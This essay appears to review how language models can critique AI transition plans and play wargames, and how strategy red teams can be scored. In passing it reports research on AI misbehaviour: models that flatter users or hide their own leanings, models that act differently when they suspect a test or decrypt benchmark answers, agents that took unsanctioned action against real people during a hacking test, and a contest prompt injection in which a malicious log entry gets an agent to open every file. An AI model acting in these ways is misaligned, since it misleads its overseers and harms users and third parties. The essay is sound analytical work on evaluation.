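Independent critics cost money, and a wargame needs a room full of people for an afternoon. A language model can do a version of either job cheaply. It can list the faults in a plan, or choose moves for a state or company in a wargame. The evidence on models as critics is better, because experimenters can plant errors in a document and count how many a model finds.

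### A procedure for model critics

A planner who simply asks a chatbot what is wrong with a plan is likely to get a list of general worries, such as weak enforcement. A more demanding procedure has four steps:

1. Several copies of a model each read the plan from a different viewpoint, without seeing the others' answers. For the sample plan, they might be a trade lawyer in the leading state, an intelligence officer in the trailing state, a developer who wants to exceed the cap without getting caught, and an official in a country that rents out data centres.
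2. Each critic quotes the clause at fault and states who would do what, and with what result. If the plan leaves something out, there is nothing to quote, so the critic describes an event that no clause covers.
3. A second model tries to rebut each objection, either by quoting a passage that already deals with it or by pointing out a false premise.
4. People sort the objections that survive and check any factual claims.

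Suppose one critic objects that either state can leave the sample plan at any time. The second model quotes clause 4, which allows a state to leave only after discovering a breach, so the objection fails. Another critic objects that clause 3 doesn't specify how much notice inspectors must give, so an operator could stop an illegal run before they arrive. The second model finds no answer in the text, so the planners have a new fault to fix. A third critic writes that a similar rule failed under an earlier treaty, and gives a name and date. Somebody has to check this, because models can invent plausible precedents.

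Some systems for reviewing scientific papers already work in a similar way. One is OpenAIReview, which Nguyen, Hao and colleagues compared with other systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). It splits a paper into passages and checks each against its neighbours and a running summary of the paper so far. It attaches every comment to a quoted passage and merges duplicate comments. Another system, Skepthical, uses ordinary software to check equations and sums, and retrieves the cited papers.

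### How many planted errors do the critics catch?

OpenAI tested model critics on computer code in 2024. It trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, partly on programs that contractors had inserted bugs into. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, which is a good reason for the fourth step.

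More recent tests use scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Litvak's first set of errors had been too easy to catch, so for this one he deleted text as well as inserting mistakes. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged that there might be others.

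This is a problem for planners because several of the worst faults in the sample plan, such as the missing regulator, are omissions. A model could check that the four clauses are consistent without noticing what is missing. A planner could give the model a checklist that forces it to look for omissions, as the hazard analysis forced the analyst to. For every duty in the plan, the model would have to say who performs it, how they learn that it is due, and what happens if they refuse.

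Instructions can make a large difference, although Litvak did not test checklists. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 new papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave some AI reviewers a one-sentence request for a referee report and others a 978-line set of instructions. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each reviewer caught in the astrophysics papers.

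| Reviewer | One-sentence request | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8 | 61.0 |

Claude Code only read each paper and replied when given the short request, but it wrote 21 programs to check the papers' figures when given the long instructions. It could have fetched the papers they cited, but it never did. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, is required to fetch cited papers. It caught 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27 per cent. A planner who wants a model to check claims about past treaties should therefore require it to retrieve the treaties, because permission alone may have no effect.

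The reviewers also read clean copies of the papers so that the researchers could count false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30 per cent in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Other language models did much of the judging, and a person checked the scoring of caught errors for only one paper.

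Even a critic that raises few false alarms can produce more comments than a busy official will read. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each paper, and about seven matched planted errors. Some of the other 44 or so may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check. When Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. Their most common complaints were about false positives and nitpicking.

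OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than the ones in these tests, so current models probably catch more errors. It is less clear how well the results apply to plans. Anyone can verify that a sum is wrong, but whether Beijing would tolerate foreign inspectors is a matter of judgement, so testers have no known answer to score a model's criticism against.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on an AI transition plan, or a systematic model critique of one. Somebody could delete the twelve-month notice period from MIRI's draft treaty and see which models detect the omission. But the original may be in a model's training data, and the model could then recall the missing article. An unpublished plan would be a fairer test. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided the problem by using only papers newer than the models' training data.

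### Twenty runs are not twenty critics

A model costs so little to run that a planner might ask it for criticism twenty times, but repeating the request helps only if different runs can find different faults. If twenty independent critics each have a 30 per cent chance of spotting a given fault, at least one of them will almost certainly spot it (1 − 0.7²⁰ = 0.999). If a model always recognises the same 30 per cent of faults and never recognises the rest, twenty runs will still find only that 30 per cent. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeats found no additional errors.

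For the same reason, an objection that turns up in all twenty runs isn't twenty times as credible. The model may make the same mistake every time.

Combining different models catches more errors than using one. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the best single model caught 71.6 per cent of planted errors and six together caught 83.3 per cent. But different models also tend to miss the same errors. Seven out of 100 errors got past all eleven systems that Litvak ranked, compared with about one in 6,500 if the systems had missed errors independently.

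Models from different companies can have the same bias on policy too. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany, and all four distorted them in similar ways. The researchers think this reflects public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and routine health spending. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also adapted poorly to the differences between the two countries. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) asked models to evaluate five economic policies and found the results "remarkably consistent across models".

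A panel of models reviewing an AI treaty might therefore concentrate on Taiwan and espionage, which people write about often, and overlook the inspectors' budget. It might also miss local knowledge like that which made the contest entry on China useful, such as why provincial officials disabled pollution monitors. At least one critic should be a person who has worked in the institutions that would carry out the plan.

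### Agreeing with the planner

Models can also adjust their advice to suit the person asking. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues asked six models 220 contested questions. They first forced each model to pick a side, then had a user who leaned one way or the other ask for help thinking the question through.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly sided with the user. Grok 4.6 argued for the side it had picked earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. A planner who begins with "we think this treaty is sound" could therefore get agreement, resistance or no clear answer, depending on the model.

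However, all six models argued at nearly full strength for whichever side they were assigned, regardless of which side they had picked themselves. This supports assigning viewpoints to the critics. One copy of the model can make the best case against signing and another the best case for it, so the planner doesn't need to ask what the model "thinks". The planner can also submit the plan twice, once as their own work and once as a rival's, and be suspicious of any fault that appears in only one of the two critiques.

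A model's own leaning is harder to notice. Its replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when the user leaned against the side the model had picked, and 16 per cent of the time when the user leaned towards it. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model never disclosed that it had a view.

### Can a model fairly judge a plan to restrict AI?

The companies that sell the best models for criticising transition plans would lose money under most of those plans. Using their models this way creates a conflict of interest, although the criticism isn't necessarily biased.

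Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for a similar bias. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies. They measured whether a company's models were especially lenient about that company, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how forgiving each model was in general. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four companies with an effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism.

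Models may also overrate AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, while the real AI jobs paid only 2.7 per cent more than closely matched jobs outside AI. A model with this bias might, when criticising a plan, exaggerate what a state gives up by accepting a cap on training.

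Neither experiment involved a treaty, and the bias could be in the opposite direction, since a company that often warns about the dangers of AI may have trained its models to approve of restrictions. A researcher could test for bias in either direction by planting two kinds of fault in a plan: loopholes that let developers continue dangerous training, and overly strict rules that stop harmless work. A model biased in favour of AI development would catch more of the overly strict rules and miss more of the loopholes.

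The model might be worse at finding loopholes than harmful rules whatever the subject, so the researcher should also give it a matching plan about something else, such as machines that make DNA. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the harmful rules and 50 per cent of the loopholes in the AI plan, but 70 and 65 per cent in the DNA plan. The gap is 25 points wider in the AI plan, which would be evidence of bias about AI if the difference persisted over enough planted faults. To test for loyalty to a particular company, the researcher could write versions of the plan that exempt different companies and give every version to every company's models.

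A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Finke and Casper found at least 23 replies in which two Claude models said they suspected this to some degree. Until someone runs such an experiment on plans, it would be sensible to use models from different companies as the critic and the rebutter. Otherwise, a shared bias could lead one model to raise a weak objection and the other to accept it.

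### How Snow Globe runs a game

A language model has to make things up to play an adversary, though doing so is a fault when it criticises a plan. Hogan and Brennen (2024) argue in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* that this tendency makes model-played games possible. Their open-source program, Snow Globe, runs games in which players can propose anything that would be possible in reality, whereas most earlier games with language models limited players to a fixed set of moves.

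In each turn, a model acting as umpire describes the situation to the players. Every player has a written persona and replies with a plan, without seeing the other players' plans. On a team, a leader combines the members' answers into one. The umpire then combines the plans into a story of what happens in the next period, such as a month. Hogan and Brennen found that they could get the umpire to add outside events with the instruction "Include unexpected consequences." The program adds the story to the record that players see in the next turn. A person can take over any of these roles.

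They tried it on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents. In one game, a company's chess-playing robot has broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. A single model plays the company's whole management. It apologises, offers to help with medical care, investigates, and promises a recall if the robot turns out to be defective. In the next development, employees are furious because most of them heard about the accident from outside the company. The model promises open forums and better communication.

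A language model finishes the game in less than a minute, while a small group of people takes twenty minutes or more. The model's answers are sensible, but nobody in them hides a report, blames a colleague or runs out of money. RAND's players learned most when they disagreed about what to do, which can't happen when the model plays a single agreeable manager.

In a second game, two fictional countries with nuclear weapons dispute a province. Hogan and Brennen gave the leaders either "dove" or "hawk" personas and ran each combination 20 times. Two doves fought in one game, a dove and a hawk in four, and two hawks in fourteen. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but fourteen is clearly higher. That isn't very surprising, because the hawks' instructions said that a war was acceptable. Hogan and Brennen caution against giving much weight to the raw probabilities.

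### Models in a nuclear crisis

Early experiments suggested that models were dangerously aggressive players. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes simulated conflicts between agents that used five off-the-shelf models. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with agents using nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models behave as people prefer.

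Also in 2024, researchers compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Developers have since replaced all these models several times.

Payne ran 21 games with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The players led rival nuclear powers, and in three games a model played against itself. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

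At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme.

Deadlines made the biggest difference to GPT-5.2. Without one, it was mostly restrained and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and kept doing so.

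These results don't show that governments would do the same. The games had winners and losers, and some scenarios presented the leader with an opportunity that might not come again, which discourages concessions. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Payne compared the models with strategic theory and historical crises, not with people playing the same game. He argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

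OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may play differently. Researchers are still testing whether AI can simulate an adversary well enough to help crisis planners. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic, designed to answer that question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control as well as escalation, which makes it more relevant to a compute treaty.

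### Using model players to test a clause

Nobody seems to have published a game in which language models play out any of the transition plans. The dispute over the overheated site would be an easy place to start with the sample plan. A planner could run 200 games with the present clause 4 and 200 with the joint panel that must report in ten days, far more than human players could manage. The planner could then change the size of the leading state's advantage, or make its president more cautious, and run them all again.

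Planners would get some of the value from reading individual games. For example, if a model playing the trailing state has its inspectors report a false breach so that it can leave the agreement, the planners can check whether clause 4 allows that.

Comparing the two sets of games is riskier. The new clause adds a deadline as well as a panel, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. Suppose the trailing state leaves in 40 per cent of games under the present clause and 30 per cent with the panel. With 200 games in each set, the difference is probably not due to chance, but it may depend on how the planner described the ten days. The planner should rewrite the players' briefs in several ways and repeat the comparison with models from other companies. If the panel helps under some wordings and hurts under others, the original difference is very weak evidence that the panel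 works. If it helps under nearly all of them, the planner has a good reason to pay for a few games with real officials.

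## How can anyone tell whether a strategy red team was right?

A planner who tries several of these methods may collect dozens of findings from officials, engineers, outside critics and language models, and some of them will be wrong. To sort them, the planner needs ground truth, which is an independent fact to check a finding against. People who attack AI models can usually get ground truth by running the attack, but those who attack strategies rarely can get it, so they have to rely on substitutes.

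### Attacks that somebody can score

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a public contest to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. They tried to produce 44 specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as revealing a secret or using a tool for a forbidden action. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to analyse log files, and a malicious entry in them causes the agent to let anyone read and change every file on the system.

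With a target that specific, it's clear whether an attack worked. Software judged the attempts, and AISI staff reviewed appeals by hand. The companies that co-sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks, so they could fix their models and try the same attacks on the next version. In *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues turned the most damaging attacks into a reusable benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules on most behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and bigger or more capable models weren't much harder to break. Anyone who had expected capable models to resist attacks better could have found out within a few months that they were wrong.

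### What the success rate leaves out

The attackers succeeded in 1.47 per cent of chats with the most robust model and 6.49 per cent with the least robust. This fourfold gap overstates the difference in safety, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, 100 attempts would break the most robust model 77 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9853¹⁰⁰) and the least robust almost always. The attackers did eventually break every model on every behaviour. Gray Swan acknowledged that the overall rate doesn't give a full picture of security.

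A low rate can also mean the attackers were unskilled or looked in the wrong place. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for organisers to settle, including which threat and vulnerability they are testing for, who is on the team, and how they will judge success. It also describes red-teaming as only one kind of evaluation and recommends using it alongside audits and other checks.

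By 2026 testers also had to deal with models that often suspect they are in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose and telling it a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

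A much smaller experiment on one of Anthropic's models seems to conflict with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to the instructions for a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two results may still be compatible, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and models may respond mainly to what they think a test is for.

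The errors can therefore go either way. OpenAI's tests made its models look worse than they were in use, and a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could make it look better. Outsiders can't tell which kind of error applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The company said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

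A model that recognises a test may also defeat it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search benchmark identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. In those cases, the score reflects the model's ability to get at the answers instead of the web-search ability the testers wanted to measure.

### Kind and wicked environments

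*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) offers a useful way to compare these tests with tests of a strategy. People learn something in one setting and apply it in another. The environment is "kind" if the two settings match closely and "wicked" if they don't. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) reports a simpler version of the distinction, in which feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind domain but missing or biased in a wicked one. A meteorologist works in a kind domain, because tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right.

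Model red teams get fairly reliable feedback on whether they were right, although it is less reliable when models behave differently in tests than in deployment. For strategy red teams, feedback is often missing or misleading, for several reasons.

If two states sign the sample plan and it collapses, the team that predicted the collapse may have identified the cause or may have been lucky, and nobody can rerun the decade to find out which. The evidence also comes late. A critic who warns that a new government will stop paying the inspectors may have to wait six years for a change of government, and by then the planners will have moved to other jobs and the AI industry will have changed greatly.

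If the two states read the red team's report and decide not to sign, they will also never learn how the agreement would have worked. Conditional forecasts don't fully solve this, for the same reason that the forecasts about an enforced pause couldn't measure what a pause would achieve. For example, Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that if the economy is likely to be bad after a Democratic win in 2026, that may be because a bad economy helped the Democrats win.

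Acting on a red team's warnings can also remove the evidence that they were right, and the red team will look worse if the planners are good at choosing which warnings to act on. Suppose a red team warns of ten faults in a plan. Six are serious, and each would cause a failure half the time if left alone. The other four are minor, and each would cause one a tenth of the time. The planners fix the six serious faults. A few years later, only the four minor warnings can still come true, and anyone who scores the team on those will find, on average, that it was right 10 per cent of the time. If the planners had fixed nothing, an average of 34 per cent of the ten warnings would have come true.

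A red team's warning can also cause the failure it predicts. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story about a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt his patients' tongues before predicting the disease, and he was always right because he was carrying it from one patient to the next on his hands. Similarly, if a red team publishes a report explaining that clause 2 exempts any site with up to 1,000 advanced chips, developers who read it may start building sites with 990. The red team would then seem to have foreseen an evasion that its own report prompted.

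### Planted faults and replayable games

A planner can avoid some of these problems by creating the ground truth. The simplest way is to have someone outside the red team plant faults in a copy of the plan, as researchers have done with scientific papers to test language models.

Suppose the planner plants ten faults in the sample plan, and the team finds seven of them, along with 14 genuine faults. If the team is equally good at finding both kinds, the 14 are about 70 per cent of the genuine faults, so there are about 20 in all and about six remain unfound. But the two kinds probably aren't equally hard to find. The planner can plant only faults they can think of, and a contradiction between two clauses is much easier to spot than a false belief about what Chinese leaders want. The test is better at identifying a poor team than at confirming a good one, because a team that finds only two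 of the ten planted faults isn't reading carefully.

Unlike real events, games can be replayed from the same point. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study forecasts of cause and effect. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like, to see the whole range of outcomes with and without the change.

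The same arrangement could test methods of red-teaming. One group would write a strategy for a player in *Freeciv*, and several others would look for its faults, some with a premortem and some with a hazard analysis. Computer players would then play 200 games with the original strategy and 200 with each repaired version. The organisers would learn which method found the faults that lost games, which counting reasons or measuring confidence can't show. *Freeciv* is too unlike diplomacy for the experiment to predict what China will do. That difference matters less for ranking the methods, because a method that can't find the faults in a strategy for a game is unlikely to do better with a treaty.

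Organisers can also give a team an old plan whose outcome is already known. They would have to disguise it, and an expert on arms control will probably recognise a famous treaty even if the countries are renamed. A language model whose training ended before the outcome couldn't have learned it, so it would suit this test better than a historian. But one old plan is only one case, and a sound plan can fail through bad luck.

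### The 2024 safety plan, two years on

For AI, the most useful past plan is very recent. *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the strategy its author believed much of the AI safety community was following in mid-2024 and reviews how it went.

The plan had three steps. Safety researchers would buy time, mainly through company safety policies strict enough to halt development when tests showed danger. They would then get useful research out of AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful, using control methods that only needed to work up to a certain level of ability. Finally, they would turn that research into technical and political solutions. The author thought people had put the least effort into the last step, which many hoped to improvise.

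The community largely carried out its part of the plan by investing in Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling current models. That makes the plan a better test case than a proposal nobody adopted. The table lists what the author thought had gone wrong by April 2026, with a judgement on whether a red team could have foreseen it.

| What went wrong | Could a red team have found it in mid-2024? |
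|---|---|
| Many companies' policies were weaker than the author had hoped, and Anthropic loosened its own | Yes. A diagram of who controls whom would have shown that each company could rewrite the rule meant to stop it |
| AI progressed so fast that full automation of coding by 2028 became plausible | Partly. A team could have asked what the plan would achieve in half the time |
| Ambitious research programmes, such as explaining how models work inside, mostly didn't pay off | Partly. The plan already treated some of them as infeasible for the moment |
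| Most of the field's talent went to Anthropic | Yes. The plan recommended heavy investment in Anthropic, so a team could have asked what would follow if the company made a serious mistake |
| The next US administration opposed AI safety efforts | Yes, as a possibility. An election was due that November |

Hindsight makes the right-hand column too generous, so strategy red-teaming looks more promising than it should. Once we know which five things went wrong, it is easy to imagine a team that foresaw them. A real team in 2024 might have listed these five among 45 other faults that never mattered. It might also have predicted that attempts to align current models would go badly, whereas the author thinks that work has gone a fair bit better than expected. Scoring such a team would require its full list, including the false alarms.

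The people involved don't agree on what the plan was. One commenter described it as the plan of one group, centred on the research hub Constellation, and said others had been working to keep different plans possible. Another disputed the claim in *Have we already lost?* that the community no longer has a real existence outside Anthropic, pointing out that there are many other organisations. The missing comparison is also a problem here. Companies that later weakened their policies may have been more careful until then than they would have been without those policies. If so, the policies achieved something, but nobody can tell how much.

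### Forecasts that come due

Planners would have had an easier task if the 2024 plan had included dated predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of dated predictions about AI itself, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

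| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
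| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Probably September 2026, though that result still needed formal checking when Todd wrote; certainly by November, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

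Forecasters were right about some things. Most had expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had much. He also thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

The verdict depends partly on whose forecasts one scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7. The same respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Several of Todd's misses also have a common cause. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether AI would stay on the faster trend it had followed since 2024, and he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who gets the trend wrong will miss on every benchmark, so several bad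 forecasts may reflect a single mistake.

Grading a whole scenario is harder still. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario against events. In February they concluded that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they raised this to roughly 75 per cent once they had data up to July. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent even on the February data. The length of coding task AI can do was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether it was compared with the curve they originally published, which contained an error, or the corrected one. They are grading their own work, but they put every prediction in a public spreadsheet, so critics can regrade it.

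These forecasts test a plan's premises, such as how fast AI will improve. They don't test what governments will do. A strategy red team can fill part of that gap by forecasting smaller events that would occur early if its objection is right. For the sample plan, it might predict that:

- the leading state's largest developer will publicly oppose foreign inspections within three months of the proposal;
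- within a year, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP will match the best model of the year before, whatever that model used;
- the legislature will cut the inspectors' funding in its second annual budget.

The red team and the planners should each give a probability for the same event, such as the developer opposing inspections, before anyone knows the outcome. A standard score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the red team gives 70 per cent, the planners give 20 per cent and the developer opposes inspections, the red team scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the planners 0.8² = 0.64. If the developer doesn't oppose them, the scores are 0.49 and 0.04. One event is weak evidence, because even if 70 per cent was exactly right, the planners would still score better three times in ten.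 The two sides would need a few dozen questions, on subjects different enough that one surprise doesn't determine all the answers.

A good record of forecasting politics may not carry over to AI. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, because forecasters who do well in other fields have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A team that can reliably predict which ministry will object to clause 3 may still misjudge how long the cap in clause 1 will matter.

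### How many faults has nobody found?

Even if every finding is correct, the planner doesn't know how many faults remain. Two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate, using a method from ecology for counting fish in a lake.

Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a plan and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the faults in the plan, its 15 faults are a quarter of the total, which must be 60:

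20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60.

Between them, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different faults, so about half have not been found. The two hospital teams found 50 failures each, with 17 in common. The same formula gives a total of about 147 failures, compared with the 83 they found together.

The calculation assumes that a fault the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, obvious faults are easier for both teams to find. Suppose the plan has 140 faults, 20 obvious and 120 obscure. The first team finds 10 of each, and the second finds 9 obvious ones and 6 obscure ones. On average, they will share 10 × 9 ÷ 20 = 4.5 of the obvious faults and 10 × 6 ÷ 120 = 0.5 of the obscure ones, for a total of 5. The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 60, although the plan has more than twice as many faults.

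Shared assumptions are the extreme case. If both teams assume that only the two signatories matter, neither will find a fault that involves a third country. The estimate would be the same whether there were five such faults or fifty. Teams recruited from the same few research institutes are likely to have this problem, and so are two copies of the same language model.

Other errors push the estimate up. False findings rarely appear on both lists, so they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. If the teams divide the work, with one taking the inspections and the other the politics, their findings will also overlap little, however few faults there are. The estimate also depends on who decides whether two findings are the same. If one judge thinks the lists of 20 and 15 have 3 findings in common, the estimate is 100, but if another thinks they have 8, it is about 38. The figure is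 safest read as a rough minimum, and only when both teams examined the whole plan and somebody has removed the false findings.

A planner can still use the estimate. An estimate of 60 when only 30 have been found is a good reason to pay for a third team, preferably one that differs from the first two in country and profession. If that team found almost nothing new, the result would be much better evidence that the list was nearly complete than the same result from a third group of similar experts.

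### Recording what the planners changed

Planners can also record what they did about each finding. AISI has published such a record for its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a hacking test had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of the design of the tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports on each promise and describes the work that remains.

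For a transition plan, the planners' written replies to each finding could go into a similar log, beside the old and new wording of the clause. A change in the text shows that the planners listened, but the advice may have been bad. To check, they could show both versions to judges who don't know which is newer and ask which is more likely to work. They could also give the new version to a team that hasn't seen the original report. Suppose they add a regulator and a daily report of computation to the sample plan. If the new team still concludes that nobody could stop an illegal run in time, the repair has failed. The team might instead object that the daily reports would reveal trade secrets, which is a problem the repair created.

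The rejected findings are the most informative part of the log, because nobody has done anything to prevent them. If the planners record why they rejected each one and how likely they thought it was to come true, someone can check in two years who was right. The 2024 safety plan had no such log, so a reviewer in 2026 had to reconstruct one from memory.

### Which kind is worth more?

Majumdar and colleagues treat red-teaming a model and red-teaming the system around it as complementary, and recommend a premortem before anyone starts building the model. But money and skilled people are limited, and the two kinds of red-teaming offer very different things.

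| | Model red-teaming | Strategy red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The 2025 contest paid $171,800 in prizes, besides staff and computing. Dangerous tests also need secure facilities | From one afternoon for a premortem to $250 million for Millennium Challenge |
| Faults it finds | Harmful things a model does under attack | Missing duties, clauses that conflict, reasons to cheat |
| Chance of a fix | Fairly good, because the developer controls the model and can repeat the attack | Good for a draft, but poor after signature, when every government has to agree to a change |
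| Stakes | Usually the harm one model can do before its developer corrects it | The whole plan, possibly with no second attempt |

The case for model red-teaming rests mainly on feedback. A false finding does little damage, because the attack fails and the tester drops it. Testing can also expose a bad repair. Gray Swan's contest also measured how often models refused harmless requests, which would have revealed whether a developer had made its model safer by making it refuse too much. Attacks accumulate as well, so next year's testers can start from this year's collection.

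Strategy red-teaming can be worth more than attacking a model, even with lower odds of success, because the stakes are higher. A $1 million exercise on a treaty might have a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious fault nobody else would have found, with a 10 per cent chance that the planners then fix it and a 5 per cent chance that governments adopt the treaty. If the fault would have cost $100 billion, the exercise is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $100 billion = $150 million on average. If a $1 million attack on a model has a 90 per cent chance of finding a fault that would cost $10 million, and a 60 per cent chance that the fault is then fixed, it is worth $5.4 million on average.

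All these figures are invented, and an argument that multiplies small chances by an enormous loss can justify almost any exercise. It also leaves out the harm a bad exercise can do. If the red team is as likely to talk the planners into a damaging change as a good one, the expected gain is zero however high the stakes. Planners get so little feedback that they may not notice which kind of advice they are taking. The value of a strategy red team therefore depends less on the size of the possible catastrophe than on whether its findings are right more often than wrong, and nobody has yet measured that for an AI transition plan.

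Some findings need no such measurement. Anyone can read the sample plan and confirm that it gives nobody the power to stop a training run, and the planners can fix the text with little effort. No attack on a model would have revealed this gap. A government drafting an agreement should look for faults like this first, because they are easy to find and confirm, and much harder to fix after signature. Claims about what a rival's leaders will do in five years are more important but harder to check, so they justify the extra work of separate teams and dated forecasts.

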